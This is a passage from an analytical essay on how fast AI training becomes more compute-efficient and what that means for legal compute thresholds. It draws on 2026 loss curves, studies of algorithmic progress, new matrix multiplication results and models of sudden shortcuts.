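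Patel and Han's factor of 3.7 fits the modest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found for post-2017 components. Their factor of 12 for data is much higher than the 3 that Gundlach and colleagues allowed, based partly on DataComp-LM, a 2024 comparison of text collections in training runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most of the older web collections it tested were within a factor of 3 of one another, although it claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection. Patel and Han's oldest collection was unusually small, and they included collections newer than DataComp-LM.

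Data quality may matter less for models near the legal thresholds, because a large model has more capacity to spare for useless text than a small one. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than training once on a larger, lower-quality collection.

Patel and Han also warn that compute savings understate the value of model research. Much of that research kept large runs from failing or running out of memory, which made more compute usable but didn't reduce the compute needed for a given result.

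| What researchers compared | Period | Total gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers with AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Published language models | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| The same models after Whitfill's correction | 2012–2023 | about 2,200 | 2.0 |
| Known improvements in very small runs | 2012–2023 | 76 | 1.5 |
| Known improvements, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
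| Model recipes and data at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 44 | 1.9 |

Small differences between the yearly averages compound, so the four totals for 2012 to 2023 range from 76 to 22,000. All the language-model rows leave out training after the initial run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

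### Catching up and moving ahead

Efficiency can improve at two different rates. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the largest training runs of the day. The AlexNet figure measures only catch-up progress, because it tracks the compute needed to match an old result. It doesn't measure how much more efficient the best image classifiers of 2019 were at their much larger scale.

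The two rates differ because some gains depend on scale and developers don't all have the same methods. A developer who reproduces an old ability needs a smaller run each year, so gains that grow with scale help less and less. But developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models, which the leaders can't do.

Comparing two recent models can overstate how quickly training is becoming more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B five months later with about 11.5 times less compute. At that rate, the gain over a full year would be about 350-fold. But DeepSeek-V3 was unusually efficient, Llama 3.1 405B may have used far more compute than it needed, and five months is a short period to extrapolate from. A fairer estimate would track the least compute anyone had used to reach a given ability by each date.

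Catch-up can be uneven even when the goal is fixed. Since May 2024, programmers have competed to train a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design to a set loss as quickly as possible, and the record time has fallen in irregular bursts. Because the record is measured in time instead of FLOP, some of the improvement comes from making better use of the chips.

Frontier AI companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train their models. According to a report in the Chinese technology press, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases much less. These included models that advanced the frontier. Grok 3 had passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, so by 2026 Anthropic could train more capable models with less compute than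 xAI had used the year before.

### The loss curves of 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood but considered shared safety measures more urgent. OpenAI measured every model on the same private sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

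The loss is measured in log-perplexity, which Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.904 therefore means that the geometric mean of those probabilities was about 40%.

The table's values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the later ones come from 机器之心. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

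| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | not given |

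In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times faster. Other ways of fitting the lines give a speedup of four to ten times. The steeper line covers less than a year, and its slope depends on only a few models.

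Anthropic published its own curve two weeks after OpenAI. The two companies used different test data, so their values aren't comparable, but Anthropic's trend over time is still informative. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, the best released model, has since reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.225. From April to November, loss fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. Fable 5.2 accounts for about half of the drop since April.

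#### Loss leaves out half of training

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3's ability score was 22 points higher. The main difference between them was reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but a lower ability score. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers this a drawback if companies use loss as a limit, but still finds loss an excellent research tool.

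Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* used 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to measure progress that loss can miss. Among models whose base versions had the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in loss. The study doesn't show whether the same holds for the secret methods of leading companies.

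#### Turning loss into compute

A seven times faster fall in loss doesn't mean that efficiency improved seven times faster, because converting loss into compute requires the floor and exponent of the scaling law. Outsiders know neither for OpenAI's models and code. Even if the exponent is 0.093, the value Gundlach and colleagues measured on web text, the result depends heavily on the floor. The drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would correspond to about 6 times as much compute with a floor of zero, about 110 times with a floor of 0.5, and more than 900 times with a floor of 0.6.

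The true factor, whatever its size, combines better methods with larger training runs. The sharp bend is still surprising, because if compute and efficiency had both grown at a steady rate, loss should have fallen more and more slowly as it approached the floor.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell so quickly

OpenAI may have begun discovering better training methods much faster in 2026, perhaps with help from AI. AI systems made rapid progress in mathematics that year, and Pachocki's post raises the prospect of similarly rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. But the loss curve alone shows only when a model that used a method appeared, not when anyone discovered the method.

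A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a member of the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Once the pretraining problems were fixed, OpenAI could apply this backlog of ordinary improvements and use the extra chips it had since acquired. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for further large runs, which usually take three or four months each. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but thinks anyone proposing another explanation should have to show that it is better.

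The flat part of the curve supports gw's argument. GPT-4o and o1 have exactly the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built both on the same base model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If OpenAI kept reusing older base models during those years, its research may have advanced steadily while the published loss barely changed. The long-run average would then be a better guide to progress than either of METR's two lines.

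Some of the bend may also come from how OpenAI measured loss. The company admits that the code sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* calls this possible but unlikely. It also raises a concern about GPT-4o, which divided text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Fewer, longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress and made the early trend look too flat. But that change came in 2024, so it can't explain a sudden drop in 2026.

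Newer models may also predict OpenAI's code better because they train on more code. Ivanov's results make this less likely to be a major factor, because among the 19 open models, those better at predicting code were generally better at predicting web text too. But none of those models came from OpenAI, and Ivanov's code samples weren't from OpenAI's private collection.

Measures of general ability show no matching change in trend, which is the biggest difficulty for any account of a sudden breakthrough. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index broke from its trend in early 2026. METR researchers hypothesize that models got better at using a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem, which could have raised benchmark scores while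 loss was flat. If progress then shifted toward pretraining, loss could have fallen sharply without any change in the overall pace.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP in place of dates. That would distinguish better methods from greater use of compute. If newer models reached a lower loss with the same compute, the methods had improved, and if all the models lay on one curve, OpenAI had just used more compute. McCandlish's statement allows only a limited version of this test for Anthropic, because a company could increase its training compute ninefold, from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and still stay below 10^26.

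## Does the classical record carry over to AI training?

Classical algorithms are relevant to AI training in two ways. Most of the arithmetic in a training run is matrix multiplication, one of the 113 textbook problems, so a faster way to multiply matrices would directly reduce the number of operations. This effect has been small so far, and the usual estimate of training compute wouldn't reflect it. The classical record may also show, by analogy, how training methods are likely to improve. The analogy is more useful than the direct effect, but only as a guide to the pattern of progress, not its speed.

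### From n³ to n^2.25

When a language model processes a batch of M tokens, each layer multiplies a matrix of numbers representing the tokens by a matrix of parameters. If the layer turns K numbers per token into N new ones, the ordinary method takes M × N × K multiplications and about as many additions. The layer has N × K parameters, so this comes to about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the figure used in the usual formula.

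Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, or eight when n = 2. In 1969 Volker Strassen set out to prove that eight was the minimum and instead found a method that uses seven, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021). His method adds and subtracts entries, multiplies seven pairs of the results, and combines the products into the four entries of the answer. Each entry can itself be a block of a larger matrix, so the method can be reused for each of the seven products. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, which lowers the growth rate to about n^2.81.

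The lowest achievable power of n is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Alman and Li (2026) note that computer scientists often conjectured that the exponent was exactly 2.

| Method or record | Exponent | Multiplications for n = 10,000, ignoring constants | Reduction from the ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 10^12 | 1 |
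| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 6 times |
| Coppersmith–Winograd, 1990 | 2.376 | 3.2 × 10^9 | 313 times |
| Record before OpenAI's results, 2026 | 2.371 | 3.1 × 10^9 | 328 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10^9 | 1,000 times |

In the 36 years after 1990, the theoretical reduction grew from a factor of 313 to a factor of 328. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall describes the improvements since 1987 as small and extremely difficult to obtain. One of them, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, lowered the exponent from 2.37287 to 2.37286, which saves about one multiplication in 10,000 at this size.

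OpenAI's October proof showed that matrix multiplication methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but it did not construct one. Within the month, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave explicit algorithms. Pass's method starts by multiplying one polynomial, an expression such as 3 + 2z + 5z², by many others. It subtracts a shifted copy of each of the others from its neighbor, multiplies the differences, and adds the results so that nearly everything cancels. This leaves an empty stretch in the sum with room for part of another product. As a result, c multiplications produce c + 1 complete products and the middle part of one more, though the polynomials must be slightly longer.

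Repeating the trick in many variables compounds the gain, and a further step turns the trick into a method for matrices. With c = 10, Pass's formula gives an exponent of at best 2.367, only slightly better than the old record. With c = 100 it gives 2.261, and the exponent approaches 9/4 only as c goes to infinity.

On November 24 OpenAI said it had proved that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument, which concerns certain networks that check whether the words in a list are all different. By this argument, a faster method would make it possible to shrink those networks below the minimum size established by a separate proof.

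### What reaches a chip

A developer can't achieve the thousandfold reduction in the table. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Strassen's method has small constants and runs on real chips, but programmers apply it only once or twice before switching to the ordinary method. Applying it once saves an eighth of the multiplications. For n = 10,000, the 18 extra additions of blocks come to only about 0.02% of the ordinary method's arithmetic.

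Memory traffic matters much more, because the chip has to write the sums of blocks to its main memory and read them back. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, derive the condition under which the saving outweighs this extra work. For square matrices and one application of Strassen's method, it simplifies to

n ÷ 26 > operations the chip can do in the time it takes to move one number

An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The version that Zhu and colleagues used moves 1.6 trillion bytes a second, or 0.8 trillion such numbers, so it can do 390 operations for each number moved. Strassen's method therefore saves time only on matrices larger than about 10,100 by 10,100, so 10,000 by 10,000 matrices are slightly too small. With 32-bit numbers, which the A100 processes about 16 times more slowly, the break-even size is about 1,300 by 1,300.

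Zhu and colleagues built software that checks this condition and picks the fastest of many Strassen-like methods, or the ordinary method if none would help. They tested it on 960 matrix shapes taken from three AI models. Fifty-seven years after Strassen's discovery, it was on average 8% to 18% faster than the best standard software, depending on the chip and number format. They tested matrix sizes and finished models, not training runs, but training uses the same kind of multiplication.

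Rounding errors limit how many times Strassen's method can be applied inside itself, because the error compounds each time. AI developers increasingly store numbers in only 8 bits, which leaves room for very few digits. Strassen's method rounds sums of matrix entries instead of the entries themselves, and the errors don't cancel when the method later subtracts one product from another. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this error for every exact method that multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications. In this model, Strassen's original version has twice the typical error of the ordinary method, and the best possible version has 5/3 times the ordinary method's error.

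| Levels of recursion | Multiplications saved | Predicted error of the best version, compared with the ordinary method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 23% | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 33% | 4.6 times |
| 13 (nearly all the way down for n = 10,000) | 82% | 766 times |

In tests on two models with about 70 billion parameters, the best version removed 10% to 55% of the extra prediction loss that Strassen's original algorithm caused. If similar errors raised the loss during training, a developer would have to use part of the saved compute to bring it back down.

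### Would a legal count register the saving?

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives the number of operations that the ordinary method needs. If the chips used a method that needs fewer operations, a count of the operations they perform would fall, but the formula would give the same result.

Suppose the formula gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP for a training run, and the developer applies one level of Strassen's method to every matrix multiplication. The chips then perform about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The run exceeds a 10^26 threshold under the formula but not when counted by the operations performed, although it produces practically the same model.

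Estimating compute from chip time doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The estimate depends on what share of their top speed the chips achieved, and engineers can calculate that share from either the operations the ordinary method would have needed or the operations the chips performed. Zhu and colleagues use the first count so that different methods are comparable, and some of the speeds they report exceed the chip's physical maximum. A developer who did the same would get the formula's total, while one who read the chip's operation counters would get the lower figure. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers both integer and floating-point operations but doesn't specify whether to count the operations performed or those the ordinary method would have needed.

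For a rule about what models can do, the formula gives a better count than the operations the chip actually performs. A faster way to multiply the same matrices changes neither the model's size nor its data, so it shouldn't change the model's legal status. With today's methods the two counts differ by perhaps a fifth, which matters only for runs near the threshold. If a practical method ever achieved the full thousandfold reduction, a 10^26 run would take 10^23 actual operations, and a threshold based on actual operations would miss nearly every run it was meant to cover. A legislature could prevent this by counting each multiplication of an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix as 2 × M × N × K operations, however the chip performs it.

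That definition would keep the threshold tied to ability but not to cost. The same run would become a thousand times cheaper, so many small companies and universities could afford to cross the threshold. This is the right result for a threshold meant to flag a dangerous level of ability, but one meant to identify the richest developers would cover too many others.

The formula does not protect against methods that reach the same ability with fewer parameters or less data, and those methods produced the gains in AI training described so far. The question is whether the history of algorithms helps predict such gains.

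### Where the analogy holds

In both classical algorithms and AI training, the gains from better algorithms grow with the size of the job. The gains are hard to compare directly because classical studies measure size by the number of items, while AI studies measure it by compute. But the compute an old algorithm needs depends on the number of items, so compute can serve as a common scale.

| Change of method | Growth in the gain for each tenfold increase in the old method's compute |
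|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, ordinary to Strassen | 1.2 times |
| Matrix multiplication, ordinary to 9/4 | 1.8 times |
| Language models, LSTM to Transformer | about 2 times |
| Sorting, n² to n log n | about 3 times |
| Maximum subarray, n³ to n | 4.6 times |

By this measure, the Transformer's advantage is well within the classical range. The figure of 2 is a rough conversion from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and depends on their fitted curves. The Transformer's growth rate could change beyond the small models they trained, whereas the classical rates are proven for every size.

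A few steps also account for most of the progress in both records. The exponent of matrix multiplication has fallen by 0.75. Strassen's discovery accounts for 26% of that drop, work over the next 21 years for 57%, work over the following 36 years for less than 1%, and OpenAI's results for 16%. In language models, Gundlach and colleagues attributed 72% of the gain they could reconstruct to the change from LSTMs to early Transformers.

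That 72% is probably too high, because their total of 3,360 leaves out better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, whose effects they considered too uncertain. At the upper end of the estimates they cite, these two improvements would multiply the total by about 5 and close most of the gap to Ho and colleagues' 22,000. The Transformer's share would then fall to about 60%.

Research effort also drives progress in both fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models AI progress with a standard theory of innovation, in which new ideas come from research effort and often become harder to find as a field advances. It cites evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors that steady progress requires ever more research. AI companies have supplied it, with total staff at the leading ones growing two- to threefold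 a year between 2023 and 2025. If that growth stopped, the classical record suggests that progress would slow, as it did for textbook problems after the 1970s.

But the two kinds of research need different resources. Karatsuba could discover and prove a faster way to multiply with pencil and paper, whereas a new training method has to be tested in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest into experiments. The few companies that can afford large experiments are therefore best placed to discover methods that help only at large scale.

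### Where it breaks down

A sorting algorithm has to work on whatever list it receives, but an AI developer chooses the training data. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data saved about three times as much compute as better model recipes. The classical record has no equivalent, because changing the input would mean solving a different problem. Gains from data could also speed up or slow down independently of gains from algorithms, since a company can buy or generate better text without any new idea about algorithms, and it can run out of good text while its methods are still improving.

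Training also has no exactly right answer. The matrix result concerns methods that give the exact product. Strassen's method on 8-bit numbers is already inexact, but a developer may accept the error if the finished model still works. Developers can also drop parts of the calculation, use a smaller model, or skip some of the data, as long as the result is good enough. Allowing approximate answers gave no speedup on most of the textbook problems but an enormous one on a few. Developers can take this kind of shortcut throughout AI training, so the classical record of exact algorithms probably understates how large a sudden gain could be.

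The goals of AI research also keep changing, whereas sorting a million items is the same task as in 1960. Researchers can measure AI progress on a fixed task, such as matching the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time this takes by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But hardly anyone still needs a model as weak as GPT-2. Developers work on abilities that no model had a few years earlier, so there is no old method to compare with. The closest classical parallel is the set of optimization problems that no solver could finish in 2001.

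### How much room is left?

Merge sort's worst case is within a few percent of the best possible, but matrix multiplication has more room for improvement. Maier reports that OpenAI's lower bound applies to every size, and that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, while the ordinary method uses a trillion multiplications, so no exact method can reduce the count by more than a factor of 2,000.

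The proof matters more for theory than for practice. An older lower bound of about 2.5n² already required some 250 million multiplications at this size, which limited any saving to a factor of 4,000. For matrices of the size that AI models use, settling the exponent therefore only halved the largest possible saving to a factor of 2,000, and nearly all of that is still out of reach for practical programs.

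None of these studies gives a comparable bound for training. The simplest kind of lower bound comes from the fact that an algorithm must at least write down its answer, which gives matrix multiplication its minimum of n² steps. For Llama 3.1 405B, reading each training token once and writing each parameter once would take roughly 1.6 × 10^13 steps. Meta used more than two trillion times as many. Even 1.6 × 10^13 isn't a true minimum, because a different model might reach the same ability with fewer parameters and tokens.

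Scaling laws include a floor on loss, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9 for their text. A regulator can't work out from that figure how little compute might be enough to reach a loss of 2.5.

Algorithms for many of the textbook problems stopped getting faster because they had reached a proven limit. Efficiency gains in AI training could also slow if ideas, data or research budgets run short, but no one has identified a limit that would force them to. A legislature therefore can't justify a fixed threshold by arguing that most algorithms eventually stop getting faster.

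### What a sudden shortcut would change

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a system's capabilities depend on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. They define efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed for a given level of capability, so a hundredfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as a hundred times more compute. Such a gain would bring older capabilities below the threshold and also move the frontier forward, because a developer with 10^26 FLOP could build what would have taken 10^28.

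If a new method's gain grows with scale, small developers benefit less. For example, if the method cuts compute by a factor of 100 for a run that used to take 10^26 FLOP, and that factor halves with each tenfold drop in the old run's compute, the factor is only 25 at 10^24 FLOP. A small developer would then need 4 × 10^22 FLOP to match an old 10^24 run, instead of the 10^22 needed if the factor were still 100. This delays the spread of a new ability but doesn't prevent it.

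The model also shows why a jump in one part of training can have a limited effect on the whole. If a system needs two processes whose compute costs add up, then

1 ÷ overall efficiency = 1 ÷ efficiency of the first process + 1 ÷ efficiency of the second

If a developer splits its compute evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, a method that cuts pretraining compute by a factor of 100 reduces the total from 100 units to 50.5, a gain of slightly less than twofold. If pretraining had taken 90 of the 100 units, the gain would have been about ninefold. The recent shift of compute into reinforcement learning therefore makes total training compute less sensitive to a breakthrough in pretraining alone, at least for developers who need both.

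Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress is fast while researchers, or AI systems, improve the part they know how to improve, and it slows when the other part takes up most of the compute. Progress also slows when a method is close to its maximum. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its potential, making fuller use of the chip can at most double the program's speed. Shortages of compute, data or human researchers can also hold progress back, though in the model these are possible bottlenecks rather than strict limits.

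A spurt could last if better AI systems sped up AI research enough to produce the next improvement. The paper roughly calculates that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The estimated effect since coding agents appeared was about 9%. That estimate dates from September 2026, before OpenAI published its loss curve, and Cunningham and colleagues thought the effect was growing. If it stays below 15%, a shortcut would require one large, prompt correction to a threshold, after which revisions could return to their old pace. If it rises above 15%, each correction would have to come sooner than the last.

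### Why the rates don't transfer

By the textbook measure, matrix multiplication for n = 10,000 would have improved a thousandfold since 1969, or about 13% a year. Zhu and colleagues' software achieves a total gain of at most a fifth. For AI training, the textbook measure instead understates progress, because it excludes data and approximations that developers have benefited from. No conversion factor can link the textbook rate to the rate for AI training, because each leaves out much of what the other includes.

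Estimated rates of improvement for AI training are also far higher than the classical median of 6% to 28% a year. For the whole training process, including the stages after pretraining, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold. At those rates, the compute needed to reach the same ability would fall by factors of about 500 and 100,000 over five years.

A schedule for lowering a compute threshold has to take its rate from AI training, even though that rate is uncertain. The classical record is more useful for judging how far off the schedule might be in any given year. Matrix multiplication algorithms hardly improved for 36 years, and then in one autumn the theoretical number of operations for n = 10,000 fell by a factor of three.

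## How many years does a fixed threshold keep its meaning?

At the rates of algorithmic progress researchers have measured for AI training, a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of ability becomes ten times too high in roughly two to six years. If the largest training runs keep growing at their long-run pace, a threshold meant to identify the leading developers becomes ten times too low in about a year and a half.

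A factor of ten is a convenient benchmark because the American thresholds are ten times the European one. Once algorithmic progress has made a 10^26 threshold ten times too high, it covers only the models that a 10^27 threshold would have covered when the law passed.

### The formula

Suppose an ability takes exactly T FLOP when a legislature sets its threshold at T, and the compute needed then falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the ability takes T ÷ g^t FLOP, so the threshold is too high by a factor of g^t. Setting that factor equal to k and solving for t gives

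years until the threshold is k times too high = ln k ÷ ln g

If the compute needed halves every year, a tenfold gap takes ln 10 ÷ ln 2, or about 3.3 years, to close. A hundredfold gap takes twice as long.

| Source of the rate | Yearly factor g | Years to a tenfold gap | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median textbook problem, 1 thousand items | 1.06 | 39.5 | 1.3 |
| Median textbook problem, 1 million items | 1.15 | 16.5 | 2.0 |
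| Median textbook problem, 1 billion items | 1.28 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Small language-model runs, if they gained 100-fold in 11 years | 1.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 15 |
| Published language models, 2012–2023 (22,000-fold) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 94 |
| Catch-up, low estimate | 3 | 2.1 | 243 |
| Catch-up, high estimate | 60 | 0.6 | 780 million |

The textbook rows imply that a legislature could leave its threshold unchanged for a decade or more, but they omit the better data and approximate methods behind much of the progress in AI. The row for small runs gives a more realistic upper limit. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 76-fold gain at that scale, which would lengthen the 5.5 years to 5.9. Runs near a legal threshold are far larger and have probably gained more, so six years is about the longest a legislature should count on.

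Each estimate is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time in language models, which puts the tenfold gap between seven months and six years away.

President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, a little over three years ago. If the rate for published language models has held since then, the formula implies that a result that would have taken 10^26 FLOP with the methods of 2023 now takes about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the lower European threshold. At the rate for small runs, the same result would now take about 2.7 × 10^25.

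The same formula shows how long a law will keep covering models as good as a particular existing one, if k is that model's training compute divided by the threshold. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed falls 2.5-fold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 with less than 10^26 FLOP after 1.8 years, and with less than 10^25 after 4.3 years. A threshold well below the leading models therefore lasts longer without revision, but it covers more models from the start.

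### How far catch-up rates reach

The last two rows come from *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. It cites estimates that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

The high estimate, a 60-fold gain each year, can't hold for long. Five years at that rate would reduce the compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run to about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single A100 chip could perform in seven minutes. The estimate more plausibly describes a short period, such as the months after a new ability appears, when competitors are copying it.

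*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates of progress against individual models. For a model with a given estimated capability, it looks for later models that matched that capability with less compute than any previous model. The data contain too few starting models of very different sizes to show whether efficiency improves faster for large runs than for small ones.

The paper also measures how much capability increases over time for a fixed amount of compute. Regulators need this to know how much better the best unregulated model gets each year if they leave a threshold where it is. If they want the threshold to keep marking a fixed ability, they also need to know how much the compute required for that ability has fallen, so they can lower the threshold to match.

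Lowering the threshold works only while officials can find the training runs. *The Closing Window* warns that dangerous models may eventually need so little compute that developers can train them on small clusters nobody monitors. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics chip would be enough, and regulation based on compute would probably no longer be feasible.

An A100, a data-center chip, can perform about 10^22 FLOP in a year at top speed, or a ten-thousandth of 10^26. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in about ten years at 2.5-fold a year, or eight years at threefold. Faster chips would reduce that time, though it would be longer to the extent that real chips are hard to run at top speed.

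### Adding sudden jumps

The formula assumes steady progress, while the classical record suggests that large shortcuts sometimes arrive without warning. A simple model can include both. Suppose the compute needed falls 2.5-fold a year, as it did for published language models, and each year also brings a fixed chance, p, of a shortcut that cuts it by a further factor of ten. At most one shortcut arrives in a year, the years are independent, and every developer adopts the shortcut at once. Then

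gap after t years = g^t × 10^(number of shortcuts so far)

Without a shortcut, the gap after five years is 94-fold. One shortcut makes it 940-fold and two make it 9,400-fold.

Classical algorithms provide little evidence for the value of p, so the table uses several. Textbook problems moved from n² steps to n in about 0.5% of years, and one in 16 years of CPLEX releases (about 6%) brought a tenfold gain. The 90th percentile is the gap that nine outcomes in ten don't exceed.

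| Yearly chance of a tenfold shortcut | Chance of at least one in five years | Median gap after five years | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| 1% | 5% | 94 | 94 | 940 |
| 5% | 23% | 94 | 940 | 9,400 |
| 10% | 41% | 94 | 940 | 9,400 |
| 20% | 67% | 940 | 9,400 | 94,000 |

The median stays the same as long as the chance of finding no shortcut is above 50%. If the chance of finding one is 5% a year, that holds for up to 13 years. The upper end moves much sooner, and a forecast that gives only the typical outcome would not show this.

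A shortcut is also a bigger threat to a rule in a field that otherwise improves slowly. If ordinary progress is 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold shortcut equals about two and a half years of progress. With p at 5%, the chance that a shortcut opens a tenfold gap before steady progress does is 12%. At the classical median of 15% a year, a tenfold shortcut equals 16.5 years of progress, and with the same p, the chance that it comes first is 57%.

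The model probably counts some progress twice, because the measured 2.5-fold rate already includes past shortcuts, such as the Transformer. If tenfold shortcuts had arrived in 5% of years all along, steady progress alone would have been about 2.2-fold a year. The median gap after five years would then be 53 instead of 94, and one shortcut would raise the gap to 530. So a regulator who extrapolates the long-run average may overestimate progress in most five-year periods and badly underestimate it in the rest.

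Other assumptions could shift the results in either direction. A tenfold gain in pretraining alone saves a smaller share of total compute when a developer spends half its compute on reinforcement learning. Developers also need time to adopt a new method. But shortcuts may cluster, as they did for several classical problems in the autumn of 2026. That would make two shortcuts within five years more likely than the model's estimate of 2% at p = 5%. A single hundredfold shortcut would also have the same effect as two tenfold ones.

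None of these changes matters as much as the steady rate. The five-year gap is 8-fold at the small-run rate and 243-fold at the low catch-up rate, which is 30 times as large, whereas a single shortcut changes the gap by a factor of ten. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews for the EU in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. These reviews would narrow the uncertainty about the steady rate, but regulators couldn't use them to predict when a shortcut will appear.

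### How many models will cross the line?

If a threshold is meant to pick out the leaders, how long it does so depends on how fast the largest training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the historical rate at 4.6-fold a year. At that pace, if a threshold starts level with the largest run, the largest run will be about ten times the threshold after a year and a half, and about 450 times the threshold after four years.

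Epoch AI's forecast uses this growth to estimate how many models will exceed each threshold. It first projects the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be spread below the largest one roughly as they were between 2010 and 2024, with a few near the top and many far below. Finally, it draws random models from that distribution and counts those above each threshold. As the largest run grows, the crowded part of the distribution rises past a fixed threshold, so the count grows faster and faster.

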